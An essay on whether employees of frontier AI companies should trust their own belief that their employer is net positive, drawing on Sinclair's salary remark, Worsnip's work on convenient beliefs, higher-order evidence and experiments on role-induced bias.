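# When Being Paid to Hold a Belief Is a Reason to Doubt It: The Case of AI Company Employees

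## Upton Sinclair's remark and the question it raises about AI companies

People often discount an opinion because the person who holds it earns money, or keeps friends and standing, by holding it. Philosophers disagree about when that is fair. The question arises for employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which build frontier AI systems, the most capable of their day. Some of these employees judge that their employer is net positive, meaning that it leaves the world better off than some alternative would. A common retort is that people paid by these companies would think so. Whether that retort has any force depends on what the person making it thinks it proves.

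The best-known form of this idea comes from Upton Sinclair (1878–1968), the American novelist whose *The Jungle* exposed conditions in the meatpacking industry. He wrote, "It is difficult to get a man to understand something ..."

### The 1934 campaign

Sinclair had been a socialist for decades when he ran for governor of California in 1934, this time as a Democrat, on a plan he called End Poverty in California. The historian Gregory (1994), who introduced a reprint of Sinclair's book about the campaign, describes a platform that mainly proposed a network of cooperative colonies where the state's 700,000 unemployed would work idle factories and vacant farmland. It also included pensions of $50 a month for elderly and disabled people. The major newspapers, many of them tied to the conservative wing of the Republican Party, attacked him ferociously. He lost on 6 November with 879,537 votes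 to Frank Merriam's 1,138,620. Sinclair then wrote *I, Candidate for Governor and How I Got Licked* in three weeks, and more than fifty newspapers serialized it.

The earliest known printing of the sentence about salary is in that serial. O'Toole (2017), in *Quote*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, cites the *San Francisco Chronicle* of 11 December 1934, and Quote Investigator's *Long history of a famous quotation* cites the *Oakland Tribune* of the same day. Both newspapers introduce the sentence with "I used to say to our audiences", so Sinclair was recalling a line from his speeches. WIST (2020), an online collection of quotations, places it in chapter 20 of the book, which it dates to 1935, though a caption on Gregory's essay has 1934. Sinclair was criticizing the editors and publishers who would not take his proposals seriously.

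Many writers have credited the line to the journalist H. L. Mencken, but Quote Investigator found no support for that. In *Ambivalence About Google*, Keyes (2009) recalls failing to confirm Sinclair as the source for a book on misquotation, then finding the words within seconds in a scanned work by Sinclair. The idea is older than Sinclair's remark. In 1893 the populist politician William Jennings Bryan wrote that argument is useless against a man whose opinion rests on a personal or financial interest, and that "the only way to deal with him is to outvote him". In a 1922 book by the English author C. E. M. Joad, a character complains that a parson cannot admit an agnostic's arguments because his salary depends on not losing to them.

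The newspapers of 1934 are a less clear example than Sinclair's remark suggests. According to Gregory, they stayed fairly quiet during the primary because they suspected that Sinclair would be easier to beat than a moderate, then attacked him once he looked able to win. An editor could use these tactics while understanding Sinclair's plan. People also did not need a publisher's salary to reject the plan, since both orthodox Socialists and mainstream economists called its colonies unworkable. And Sinclair, in explaining his own defeat, had his own reasons to prefer an account in which his opponents could not see the point.

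### Lying, not looking, and sincere conviction

People who repeat the remark may be making any of three charges. They may mean that people on a payroll lie, that they avoid awkward questions, or that they reason about those questions and end up sincerely believing what suits them.

Sinclair's word "understand" doesn't fit a liar well, since a liar has to understand what he denies. Joad's parson, who cannot "admit" the agnostic's arguments, might privately see their force. Bryan wrote of an opinion, which sounds sincere, and he had given up on changing it.

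Each charge needs its own evidence. Suppose an engineer at an AI company tells a friend that the company is net positive. If she is lying, she will talk differently to people she trusts. If she has never examined the question, one good critical essay might quickly change her mind. If she is sincere and has examined it, she says the same thing in private, has read the essay, and has a reply to it, possibly a good one. Her salary alone is not enough to show which of these describes her.

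The concern here is mainly with sincere conviction. Lies can sometimes be countered by exposing them, and ignorance by providing information, but neither does much to change a belief that someone has thought about and sincerely holds.

In *Suspiciously Convenient Beliefs and the Pathologies of (Epistemological) Ideal Theory*, the philosopher Worsnip uses examples that isolate this case. Connor is a billionaire who would gain greatly from the end of income tax and has become convinced that taxing income is theft. Worsnip stipulates that Connor is sincere and has fairly sophisticated arguments, which he thinks people without his money should also appreciate. Worsnip still finds the belief suspicious because it fits Connor's interests so neatly, which makes it fairly likely that those interests steered his thinking without his noticing. Worsnip does not claim to know that they did. He draws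 his examples from both the right and the left. They also include a conservative judge whose readings of the plain meaning of statutes reliably favour the rulings she would like, and a socialist politician, close to the unions, who rejects economists' claims that protecting American jobs keeps poor countries poor.

A belief can suit a person because they would benefit if it were true, or because holding it is comfortable whether or not it is true. Connor's taxes would fall if enough voters thought taxation unjust, even if they were mistaken, but he would rather believe that justice is on his side than campaign as a hypocrite. The engineer's interest in her belief is also mostly comfort. She is paid the same whether or not the company is good for the world, and the company may well go on paying her if she has doubts. But if she came to think the company harmful, she would have to choose between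 her job and her conscience. Worsnip's socialist avoids a similar choice by believing that protection helps both workers at home and the poor abroad, so he never has to weigh one group against the other.

"Stake" is therefore a better word than "salary" for what might bias someone's judgment. A stake is anything a person gains or loses depending on whether they hold a belief or whether it is true. Money is one kind, and for AI company staff it often includes equity (shares, or rights to shares, in the employer), sometimes in large amounts. Status, friendships and self-respect are stakes too, and all of them can depend on a belief even if the person earns no salary.

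A stake would lead to a sincere belief through what psychologists usually call motivated reasoning, in which what people want to believe shapes how they gather or weigh evidence, usually without their noticing. Worsnip separates this from wishful thinking, in which the wish that something were true produces the belief, and stresses that the influence is typically indirect. People can't believe that a company does good simply by wanting to, but they can look for errors in a hostile report and not in a friendly one, or stop reading when they find an answer they like. This blurs the line between not looking and sincere conviction, since choosing what to skip is part of how a person gathers evidence.

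### A false belief and a badly supported one

Even if pay did shape the engineer's belief, she could still be right about the company. Anyone who concludes from her pay that she is wrong commits the genetic fallacy, which *Genetic Fallacy* (2018), a chapter in a handbook of bad arguments, describes as advocating a conclusion solely on the basis of origin. *Why the Genetic Fallacy Is Not a Fallacy* (2021), a post on the Blog of the American Philosophical Association, gives the example of attacking smoking bans because Nazi Germany had one. The attack fails because overwhelming evidence shows that smoking is harmful, and people would have discovered this even if the Nazi party had never existed. In a 1941 essay, C. S. Lewis mocked a related habit he called Bulverism, in which a critic assumes that his opponent is wrong and moves straight on to the psychology of the mistake.

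But the critic can draw a more modest conclusion, that the engineer's belief is a worse guide to the truth than it would be if she had no stake in it. The origin of the belief is relevant here because the conclusion is about how well the belief is supported. This is a debunking argument, which lowers confidence in a belief by pointing to how the holder came by it, without arguing that it is false. *Debunking argument*, a short entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, defines the term in nearly the same way but emphasizes undermining the belief's justification. So it is a fallacy to treat "you are paid to think so" as proof that the company does harm, but it may be a perfectly sound reason to put less weight on the engineer's opinion.

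Vavova's *Irrelevant Influences* (2016) gives an example in which you have reason to doubt a belief but no evidence that it is false. Suppose you learn that a hypnotist planted your belief that Portland is the capital of Maine. The hypnosis is no evidence about Maine, since a hypnotist could have planted a true belief just as easily, but you should still be less sure than you were.

Her paper starts with a more ordinary case that doesn't involve money. G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961, and later noticed that philosophers of his generation from Oxford tended to accept the distinction between statements true by their meaning and statements true because of how the world is, while those from Harvard tended to reject it. Both groups knew the same arguments. It disturbed Cohen that he accepted the distinction, in some sense, because he had gone to Oxford, since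 going to Oxford was no reason to think it sound.

One response is to dismiss the worry. Vavova attributes this response to the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin: a person who has good reasons for a belief can feel lucky that their upbringing inclined them towards what the evidence supports. The engineer could similarly say that her arguments for the company are either good or bad, and that her salary is not one of their premises. Vavova answers that this reasoning would let people ignore even the strongest evidence of error, such as evidence that they had been brainwashed, as long as it concerned how they had judged and not the question itself. That seems decisive against dismissing such worries as a general policy, but it does not show that a salary undermines judgment as much as hypnosis would. Every belief owes something to influences that have no bearing on its truth, and if all of them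 were disqualifying, hardly any belief would survive. Vavova therefore separates whether an influence is irrelevant to the truth from whether it gives grounds for doubt, and she says plainly that her account will not make it easy to settle a given case. A further argument is needed to establish when people should doubt their own convenient beliefs.

How much a listener should care about the source of a claim depends largely on what other evidence there is. With smoking, the medical evidence is so strong that nobody needs to care who first proposed a ban. The engineer's claim has no comparable backing, because it concerns how the world would have gone without her company, which nobody can observe. A friend who hears it is relying on her judgment, so anything that makes her judgment less reliable matters to him. If he ignores her opinion altogether, he is back where he was before she spoke,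 with no new reason to think that the company does harm.

### Net positive compared with what?

All this assumes that the engineer and her friend have the same claim in mind, and they may not. "Net positive" means leaving the world better off than some alternative would have, and people seldom say which alternative they mean.

One possible comparison is with a world in which the company did not exist. That comparison depends on what its staff, investors and customers would have done instead. They might have gone to a more careless rival, or there might have been fewer rivals, if the company's early success drew the others in. "Not existing" could also mean either never having been founded or closing tomorrow, and closing might do no good if the company has already started a race.

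The company might instead have slowed down. Whether that would have been better depends on whether competitors would have slowed down too or passed it, and on whether anyone would have used the extra time.

Or we could suppose that only this one employee didn't work there. Then the answer depends on who would do her job, how well they would do it, and what she would do instead. Strictly, this is a question about her contribution, though people often confuse it with the question about the company.

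The answers can differ widely and still all be true of one company. Suppose a company employs many careful safety researchers and also releases new models faster than anyone else. If nobody had founded it, a more reckless firm would have led the field, so the company is net positive compared with its never having existed. But if it had released its latest model a year later, its imitators would also have moved more slowly and governments would have had another year to prepare, so it is net negative compared with a slower version of itself. If the engineer who maintains its billing software left, the company would hire someone equally good within a month, so her presence makes almost no difference either way.

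An employee can therefore sincerely, and even correctly, call her company "net positive" while a critic sincerely denies it, because they are comparing the company with different alternatives. Motivated reasoning can easily influence which alternative a person chooses. "Better than the worst firm that might have replaced us" is an easier standard to meet than "better than we would be if we slowed down", and an employee who is convinced that her company meets the easier standard may feel that she has addressed both. A critic can make the opposite mistake by comparing the company with an ideal competitor that nobody was going to found.

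The word "company" is also ambiguous. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI teams are part of much larger businesses, so an employee there might be judging only the AI work or the whole corporation, including its advertising. The employee might also be judging the company's record so far or its expected future. Someone can think that a company's products have done more good than harm to date and also that its plans carry a risk of catastrophe large enough to outweigh all of that good. That person could honestly answer either yes or no.

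## Why a convenient belief is grounds for doubting oneself

Suppose the engineer settles on one meaning of "net positive", that the world is better off than it would have been if nobody had founded her company. She sincerely believes this and has reasons for it. Then she notices how well the belief suits her, since it lets her keep a job she enjoys with a clear conscience. Worsnip argues that she should now be less confident, even though she has learned nothing new about the company.

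His argument has three premises. If a belief is suspiciously convenient, that is at least some evidence that motivated reasoning produced it. Evidence that motivated reasoning produced a belief is at least some evidence that the belief is irrational. People who get evidence that one of their beliefs is irrational should lower their confidence in it. If all three premises are true, the engineer should be less sure of her belief once she notices how convenient it is, even if nobody has found a flaw in her reasons.

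### Convenience as a sign of motivated reasoning

Worsnip begins by arguing that motivated reasoning is common. He cites experiments on subjects as different as caffeine and the death penalty, and infers that there is some chance it lies behind any given political belief. A convenient belief is also the one that motivated reasoning would produce. If the engineer reasoned without bias, it is a coincidence that she reached the same conclusion a biased person would have. Such coincidences do occur, so the convenience doesn't prove that she was biased, but it makes bias more likely.

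On a single yes-or-no question, holding the convenient answer is only modest evidence of motivated reasoning. An unbiased person might reach that answer half the time. If a motivated reasoner always reaches it, learning that someone holds it doubles the odds that she is a motivated reasoner. If the chance was one in five before, it is now one in three.

A pattern of convenient conclusions makes a much bigger difference than a single one. Worsnip's conservative judge reaches a convenient reading in case after case. On the same assumptions, five convenient answers out of five multiply the odds by 32, which raises a chance of one in five to eight in nine. This calculation treats the five answers as independent, and often they aren't. A person who thinks that new technology nearly always helps people will reach many conclusions that suit a technology company, and all of them may come from that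 one opinion, in which case she has only one or two coincidences to explain.

A pattern across people can also be grounds for self-doubt. If several judges with different politics each keep finding that the law supports their own views, Worsnip thinks motivated reasoning is probably influencing judges on all sides, and that any one judge would need a special reason to think herself immune. Similarly, if engineers at five rival AI companies each decided, after joining, that their own employer was the most responsible of the five, at most one group could be right. Every engineer who learned of this would then have more reason to suspect her own reasoning. The claim that a company is better than nothing is different, because it could be true of all five.

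A belief can fit a person's interests because the belief came first. An engineer might well choose a company because she already thinks it does good, and her job and her opinion would then match without any bias. Worsnip's billionaire, by contrast, presumably didn't get rich by opposing income tax. So the inference from convenience to motivated reasoning is stronger when the stake came before the belief.

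In *You just believe that because*, White (2010) doubts that facts about the origin of beliefs add anything to the ordinary problem of disagreement. The engineer already knows that thoughtful people disagree with her about the company, and perhaps that is all she needs to worry about. White imagines one disagreement in which opinions are scattered at random and another in which they line up with people's backgrounds or interests. He thinks the second gives no stronger reason for doubt than the first.

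Worsnip replies that the correlation is evidence about what caused the opinions. Random disagreement shows at most that one side has reasoned badly. But if opinions follow people's interests, motivated reasoning becomes more likely on both sides, and both may be too confident. This seems right when opinions correlate with something that could motivate a belief, though the argument would be weaker if they correlated with, say, height. Vavova adds that people can have reason to doubt an opinion even when nobody disagrees. If they discovered that a dictator had brainwashed all of them into the same opinion, they would have reason to doubt it despite their agreement.

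### Why some influences are harmless

Motivated reasoning usually involves giving too much weight to evidence for the desired view and too little to evidence against it, or mistaking evidence against the view for support. A person who reasons this way ends up more confident than her evidence warrants, which is what Worsnip means by calling her belief irrational.

Worsnip admits that some cases are less clear. A person might gather evidence selectively but judge correctly what she has gathered, and philosophers disagree about whether that is irrational. Either way, if she realizes she has read mostly material that supports her view, she has reason to expect the rest to be less supportive. A person might also accept the arguments on one side because she wants to, and those might really be the better arguments. Since people can't tell by introspection whether they have been lucky in this way,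 he concludes that evidence of motivated reasoning is still some evidence of irrationality.

White's other challenge is about influences that nobody minds. He believes that Hume was born in 1711, and he wouldn't believe it if he had never studied philosophy. His education has no bearing on when Hume was born, yet it would be absurd for him to doubt the date for that reason. He asks why other influences are supposed to be a problem if ones like this are harmless.

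Worsnip answers that studying philosophy gives White no reason to suspect that he learned the date by a bad process. An engineer likewise knows the layout of her office only because she works there, and she can trust that knowledge. An influence on her beliefs is grounds for doubt when it suggests that something went wrong in her reasoning, and a close fit between a belief and her interests does suggest that.

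White concedes that if people learned that a coin flip inside their heads had fixed one of their moral beliefs, they should be less sure of it. White explains this by saying that such people aren't really engaged in moral reasoning. Worsnip therefore changes the example so that the coin sets off reasoning: heads leads to the best available argument for the belief, and tails to the best argument against it. He thinks discovering this would be just as disturbing. The revised example resembles motivated reasoning because in both cases the person has a real argument, but something other than its merits helps explain why she accepts it.

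Silva (2016), in *Etiological information and diminishing justification*, gives a different argument against White. When religious believers learn that they owe their faith to their upbringing, it often seems reasonable for them to become slightly less confident. Silva argues that this is reasonable only because the belief has become less justified. He rejects the reply, which a defender of White could make, that the believers are merely blameless because they have been misled about what counts as a reason. He accepts that further information can remove the worry, such as the discovery that people with the same upbringing are unusually good judges of the subject.

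### The pilot who cannot rely on her own calculation

Worsnip's remaining premise is that evidence of irrationality should lower a person's confidence in the belief itself. Such evidence is called higher-order evidence because it is about how well the person judged the evidence, rather than about the question. Christensen (2010), in *Higher-Order Evidence*, contrasts it with an updated weather forecast, which may give you reason to change your mind about whether it will be sunny tomorrow but doesn't suggest that you misread the old forecast.

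The usual example is a pilot, called Aisha in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence*, who is flying an unpressurized plane and wonders whether she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She knows that her gauges, dials and maps support one answer or the other to a degree of 0.99. She calculates that she has enough, which is the answer the instruments support. Then she checks her altitude and sees that she is at serious risk of hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that impairs people's reasoning while they still feel clear-headed. She knows that pilots at this altitude get such calculations right only half the time.

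Aisha would be reckless to head out over the Pacific as confidently as before, even though the altitude doesn't affect how much fuel is in the tank. If half of the calculations made at this altitude come out wrong, she should be about as unsure as if she had never done hers. Somebody on the ground with the same readings would have no such reason for doubt, because the altitude affects only Aisha's thinking. Similarly, the engineer's job gives her a reason to distrust her own judgment that a friend with no stake may lack, even if both have read the same arguments.

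Aisha can't use her answer to show that she is unaffected. If she reasons that the instruments show she has enough fuel, and that this is the answer she reached, she is relying on the very calculation she needs to check. In *The Limits of Rational Belief Revision*, Vavova compares this to a patient whose optometrist warns him that he may be colour-blind. The patient points to a chair and says that it is blue and looks blue to him, so his colour vision must be fine.

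Vavova's earlier paper gives a general principle for such cases. People must revise their confidence in a belief, as far as they can, to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken about it. Being mistaken includes being irrational or overconfident, as well as having a false belief. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the belief in question or on the arguments and evidence for it, but it can draw on anything else they know.

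G. A. Cohen worried that he accepted a philosophical distinction only because he had studied at Oxford. He could not reassure himself by saying that the distinction was sound and Oxford had therefore taught him well. But if he had known that Harvard's leading philosopher was very charismatic and Oxford's was a bore, he could have argued that Harvard students were more likely to be swayed by their teacher's charisma. That argument would not depend on which university was right about the distinction.

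The principle applies only when there is some reason to suspect a mistake. Vavova imagines an experiment in which people read data about pet therapy for chronically ill elderly patients. The experimenters have used subliminal images to prime half of them towards a particular reading of the data. One woman finds the data compelling, then receives an email that explains the experiment but doesn't say which group she was in. She can't dismiss the email by reasoning that, since pet therapy works, she must have been in the half that wasn't primed. The experimenter has less reason to worry, because although somebody could have secretly primed her too, she has no evidence of it.

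This difference also keeps Vavova's principle from leading to general scepticism. The principle requires people to respond only when they find evidence of a particular, ordinary kind of error. A stricter rule would require them to show independently that they are reliable before trusting any of their beliefs. Nobody could obey that rule, because a person who set aside all her beliefs would have nothing left to judge her reliability with.

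A salary is quite different from a shortage of oxygen. The engineer has no record showing that half of people in her position get this question wrong, and the effect on her is probably much milder. But she knows in which direction she is likely to have erred, because a motive pushes people towards the answer they want, whereas hypoxia could have pushed Aisha towards either answer. This gives the engineer an advantage because, as Vavova points out, people often can't correct for an influence without knowing how it has affected them.

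The philosophers Avnur and Scott-Kakures discuss this kind of bias in *How Irrelevant Influences Bias Belief* (2015). According to Worsnip, they think higher-order evidence can undercut a person's justification for holding a belief as she does, even though the evidence for the belief still supports it as well as before. On this view, the engineer could have excellent arguments and still be less entitled to be confident in them.

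### Whether only the arguments matter

Some philosophers reject the conclusion about Aisha. They think she should believe whatever the instruments support, and that the engineer should keep her belief if and only if the evidence about the company supports it. Worsnip calls this position Anti-Significance.

Evidence that the engineer's belief is irrational can alert her to a mistake she hasn't noticed, even if she already had enough information to avoid it. Eyal Tal, one of the philosophers Worsnip answers, argues that she should ignore such evidence because she knows it must be either misleading or superfluous. If her belief is rational, the evidence is misleading. If it isn't, she already ought to give it up, so the evidence is superfluous. But the evidence would be superfluous only if she never overlooked anything.

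Worsnip thinks that most of the case for Anti-Significance depends on what he calls ideal theory. Philosophers who use ideal theory advise everyone to imitate a perfect thinker, or judge a rule by what would happen if people followed it perfectly. A perfect thinker could safely ignore any suggestion that she had reasoned badly, since it would always be false. Ordinary people who try to believe only what the evidence supports have to rely on their own sense of what it supports, which motivated reasoning distorts, so they would keep nearly all of their convenient beliefs. They could also insist that critics refute their arguments before questioning their motives, a demand that is hard to meet when the dispute is about values or how to weigh each piece of evidence.

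The best reply to Worsnip is that a rule can be correct even if people apply it badly. People who try to give the right change sometimes miscount, but they should still give the right change. Worsnip may have shown only that it is unwise to tell people to look at nothing but the arguments. He credits White himself with suggesting this reply.

Part of Worsnip's answer is that a rule about belief is true partly because it serves the purposes we should want such rules to serve. On his view, one of those purposes is to let us criticize self-serving arguments. He admits that this is controversial, and a reader who thinks truth and usefulness are separate has no reason to accept it. He also argues, without relying on this view, that if people are bad at judging their own convenient beliefs, they ought to follow a policy of lowering their confidence in them. That is enough to settle what the engineer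 should do, at least in the sense of "ought" that could guide her.

Opponents can also argue that people should believe what their total evidence supports, and that the engineer's pay is not evidence about her company's effect on the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version of this argument in which Aisha's readings entail that she has enough fuel. They still entail it after she looks at the altimeter, so it is hard to see how her evidence could have stopped supporting her answer.

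Some philosophers who find this persuasive say that Aisha should remain confident about the fuel and also accept that her evidence probably doesn't support her answer. The engineer would have to say, "My company is net positive, and I probably don't have good enough reasons to think so." Sophie Horowitz objects that this would permit ridiculous self-congratulation. After many such flights, Aisha could compare her answers with what she believes about the fuel, find that they always agree, and conclude that hypoxia has never affected her.

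Philosophers have not agreed on a theory of how higher-order evidence works, and the existing theories have problems. If people must heed evidence of their own errors, they might even have to doubt that rule, since able philosophers reject it. But it is much clearer that Aisha should not trust her calculation than that any of these theories is correct. Anyone who says that only the arguments matter needs to explain why she would be reckless to fly on, and splitting the question does not explain it very well.

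The engineer should also be careful about why she finds Anti-Significance attractive, the view that discovering irrelevant influences on a belief is, in itself, no reason to doubt it. Worsnip describes a religious philosopher who argues for this view. It is convenient for someone who wants to keep the faith she grew up in, and it would be equally convenient for an engineer who wants to keep her job.

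### An engineer who accepted an offer and then changed her mind

Suppose that when the engineer applied, she thought the company was about as likely to be net positive as not. She accepted its offer because she liked the work and the pay. Over the next three months she read both critics and defenders of the company and talked to her new colleagues. She came to accept the argument that a less careful rival would have led the field if her company had never existed, and because of it she is now 90 percent confident that the company is net positive compared with that alternative. She then notices that she did this reading and formed this view after she had accepted the job.

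Worsnip warns against saying, in the description of a case, whether the argument is actually good. Readers who know that it is good tend to imagine that the engineer knows this too, and then she has nothing to worry about. But she knows only that the argument seems good to her, and it would also seem good if her reasoning were motivated.

She accepted the offer before she formed the belief, so she can't explain the fit between her job and her belief by saying that she joined a company she already admired. Another harmless explanation may be that she had never thought hard about the question until the new job gave her a reason to. In that case, the job would resemble the education that taught White when Hume was born. She needs to find out which explanation is more likely without assuming that the argument about the rival is sound.

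She can check some of the relevant facts herself. She may remember hearing the same argument a year earlier and thinking it weak. If she has learned nothing since then that strengthens it, her change of mind looks suspicious. She can also ask what else she has changed her mind about. If in the same three months she decided that regulation would be premature and that the company's best-known critics were merely bitter, her changes of mind fit the sort of pattern that Worsnip describes. They fit it less well if she also decided that the company's safety testing was inadequate and complained about it to her manager.

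White suggests that people who discover an irrelevant influence on a belief should re-examine their arguments, but not lower their confidence merely because of the discovery. Worsnip objects that the same motive can distort the re-examination. The engineer could reread the critics, find them unconvincing again, and still not know why. Checking can be useful even so. Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, argues that the importance of irrelevant influences goes beyond whether they defeat a belief, since they can also give a person a reason to investigate further. But the engineer will learn more from evidence she has not yet judged, or from someone who doesn't share her stake, than from rereading the same essays. In the meantime, she has to decide how confident to be.

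A rough calculation shows how far she might lower her confidence. Suppose she thinks there is a 40 percent chance that her job steered her reasoning. If it did, she will treat that reasoning as worthless and return to the 50 percent she started with; if it didn't, she can keep her 90 percent. Weighting each outcome by its probability gives 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 90, or 74 percent. If she puts the chance of bias at only 10 percent, she ends up at 86. The numbers are invented, and treating biased reasoning as worthless is probably too harsh, since even people with strong motives respond somewhat to evidence.

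At 74 percent, the engineer still thinks the company is probably net positive. Worsnip concludes only that she should be less confident, and he denies that higher-order evidence always requires people to give up a belief. Whether she should still say she believes it depends on how confident someone must be to count as believing something. Even if she were certain her job had steered her, she would only go back to 50 percent.

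Most of the difference between 74 and 86 comes from her estimate of how likely it is that her job influenced her. She can't work that out by philosophy, because it depends on how often having a stake in a question changes what people sincerely believe about it.

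## Experiments on whether a stake changes what people sincerely believe

A survey of AI company staff could not show how often a stake changes people's minds, because some employees might say what suits their employer without believing it, and others might have thought well of the company long before it paid them. Psychologists and economists have designed studies that avoid both problems, though in settings very different from an AI company, such as mock lawsuits, investment advice, debating tournaments and the assessment of criminal offenders.

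### Telling belief from talk and cause from selection

Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, describe a classic study by Hastorf and Cantril, who asked students at Princeton and Dartmouth to count the infractions in a contentious football game between the two universities. Each team's supporters counted fewer infractions by their own team than the opposing supporters did. Loyalty may have changed what the students saw, but loyal students could also have seen fouls and left them out of the count without penalty.

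Experimenters can make that kind of loyalty expensive by paying people for accurate answers. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) asked people how likely a statement was to be true and gave them a chance at a cash prize that depended on their answer. If a person answers r, between 0 and 1, her chance of winning is 1 − (1 − r)² when the statement is true and 1 − r² when it is false. Someone who privately thinks the statement is 70 percent likely to be true has a 79 percent chance of winning if she says so, but a 75 percent chance if she says 90 percent. The honest answer gives her the best chance whatever she believes. But exaggerating lowers her chance by the square of the exaggeration, so the rule deters large exaggerations far better than small ones. Exaggerating by 20 percentage points lowers her chance by 4 points, while exaggerating by 3 lowers it by less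 than a tenth of a point.

Private choices also test whether a belief is sincere, because someone who is only pretending to like an investment has no reason to buy it. Schwardmann and colleagues summarize an experiment by Chen and Gesche in which some participants acting as financial advisors earned a commission for recommending one asset. When these advisors later chose for themselves, they were 17 percentage points more likely to pick that asset than advisors without a commission. The sample was only 99 people, but their own earnings were at risk, so the result is hard to explain as pretense.

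Neither method deals with selection, the possibility that employees joined a company because they already admired it, but random assignment does. If people are given a stake at random, those on the two sides will have held much the same opinions beforehand, so a consistent difference afterwards must come from the stake. AI companies don't hire at random, so the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers assign people to sides.

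### Plaintiffs and defendants with the same file

Babcock and colleagues paired 98 MBA students and randomly assigned one in each pair to be the plaintiff and the other the defendant in a lawsuit over a collision between a motorcycle and a car. The plaintiff was suing for $100,000. Both students received the same 27 pages of facts and testimony, then had half an hour to reach a settlement. If they failed, the plaintiff would receive whatever a real judge had awarded after reading the same file.

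Before negotiating, each student guessed the judge's award and could earn money or points towards a course grade by guessing accurately. The judge had awarded $30,560. In the 26 pairs who negotiated without further instructions, plaintiffs guessed an average of $21,783 more than defendants. The bias also hurt students in the negotiation, because people who expect too much from a judge turn down reasonable offers, and each side lost $5,000 in legal fees for every five minutes without a deal. More than a third of these pairs failed to settle.

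This is good evidence of sincere belief, since the students had little to gain by writing down a number they thought was wrong. A student might have wanted to look like a committed negotiator, but he would have given up money to do so.

Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) used the same lawsuit in an earlier experiment, *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, to test when the bias arises. They told some of their 94 participants which side they were on before they read the file, and told the rest afterwards. Both groups negotiated with the same amount at stake. According to figures Schwardmann and colleagues collected from the study, the gap between plaintiffs' and defendants' predictions was about $25,500 larger when people knew their side while reading. This suggests the stake worked mainly by affecting how people read the evidence, and had much less effect on judgments they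 had already made.

Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory. Participants who knew their side before reading again settled less often, but the difference was much smaller than in the original, and a Bayesian analysis of the new data mostly favoured a model with no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner attribute this to the small size of the effect and still call the replication successful, which is generous for the settlement results. The results for beliefs replicated somewhat better. Schwardmann and colleagues calculate that the effect on predictions of the award fell from 0.93 standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual answers vary) to 0.39, and the effect on what people considered a fair settlement fell from 1.09 to 0.65.

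Hippel and Hoeppner also found that participants who knew their side gave more weight to the legal arguments that helped it, and this accounted statistically for the whole effect on settlement. They didn't control the weighing directly, so this finding is less secure than the effect of the timing. But it fits Worsnip's account, in which motives influence belief indirectly, by way of the evidence.

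Taking a side can bias people even when they have no one left to persuade. *Role Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glockner, 2014) describes an experiment by Simon and colleagues in which participants were assigned roles on one side of a case. They were told that the judge had already decided the case, but not how, and that they would later help the judge draft the opinion. Their own verdicts leaned towards their assigned side, and their view of the evidence as a whole shifted in the same direction.

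Giving people a side does not always produce the bias, though. In the bargaining experiment reported in *Forming beliefs about adjudicated outcomes*, only people who already had extensive experience of their assigned role were too optimistic about how the dispute would end. This also counts against the idea that experience cures the bias.

### Learning about the commission too late

Like the lawsuit experiments, which varied when people learned which side they were on, *Bribing the Self* (Gneezy, Saccardo and colleagues, 2020) varied when people learned about a financial incentive. Participants acted as advisors, recommending one of two investments to a client for a commission that depended on which one they recommended. Some learned about the commission before they evaluated the investments and others only afterwards.

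All the advisors knew what they would earn from a recommendation before they made it, but those who learned about the commission before evaluating the investments were more likely to give biased advice. Willingness to mislead a client for money doesn't explain this difference, because an advisor could do that whichever order the information came in. Gneezy and colleagues explain it as self-deception. An advisor who already knows which investment pays her a commission can persuade herself, as she compares the two, that it is also the better one. If she has already decided that the other investment is better, she would have to overrule a judgment she remembers making, which is harder to do while thinking of herself as honest.

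The order also affected what the advisors said they believed. According to Schwardmann and colleagues, the share of 900 online workers who believed that the client would prefer a particular investment differed by 34 percentage points between the two orders. The advisors earned nothing for getting that question right, so some of them may have been justifying their advice after the fact. Their recommendations changed too, which is better evidence for self-deception because a dishonest advisor had the same reason to be dishonest in both groups.

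The engineer who accepted a job and then spent three months reading about the company is like an advisor who knows her commission in advance. A colleague who carefully studied the same arguments before any recruiter called is more like the advisors who learned about their commissions late, so his judgment deserves more trust, at least at first. The experiments don't show how long this advantage lasts, and over several years at the company he will have to judge new evidence while he has a stake in the conclusion.

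### Debaters who take a side by lot

Most of these participants were students or online workers doing an unfamiliar task. Competitive debaters are used to arguing for positions they don't hold, so they might be better at keeping their arguments and opinions separate. Schwardmann and colleagues studied 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international tournaments between 2019 and 2021.

In each round the organizers announced a motion, such as one regretting the European Union's introduction of freedom of movement, and randomly assigned teams to propose or oppose it. The debaters had 15 minutes to prepare, without doing research. Just before the debate, they answered questions for a chance at a cash prize. They judged factual claims that would help one side if true, such as whether more than 35 percent of British respondents to a 2018 survey thought Europe's open-border area had more disadvantages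 than advantages for their country. They also estimated how likely the proposing side was to win most of the debates on the same motion in other rooms. Finally, they divided up to ten euros between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion.

Before the tournament, debaters who would later argue for and against the motions gave the same answers on average to the factual questions. After 15 minutes of preparation, the two sides differed by about 7 percentage points on the facts and 6 on which side would win elsewhere. Adjudicators, who knew the motions but had no side, gave answers between those of the two sides, so a debater typically moved by only about half the gap, or 3 to 4 points. The charity results were weaker. Before the debates, the difference in donations was too small to distinguish from chance across the four tournaments, although it was clear at the two held in person.

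After an hour of debate, the two sides still differed by 5 points on the facts and by 8 on which side would win other debates. The debaters had been listening, since they could list more arguments for the other side than before. The next day, the gap on the facts was still about 80 percent as large as right after the debates, even though the debaters had argued other topics in between.

The two sides' beliefs about the facts differed by about 10 points among debaters with fewer years of experience and about 4 points among those with more, but experience made no visible difference to how far apart they were on which side had the stronger case. Judging the stronger case is closer to what an AI company employee has to do, since whether a company is net positive depends less on any single fact than on how to weigh many facts together.

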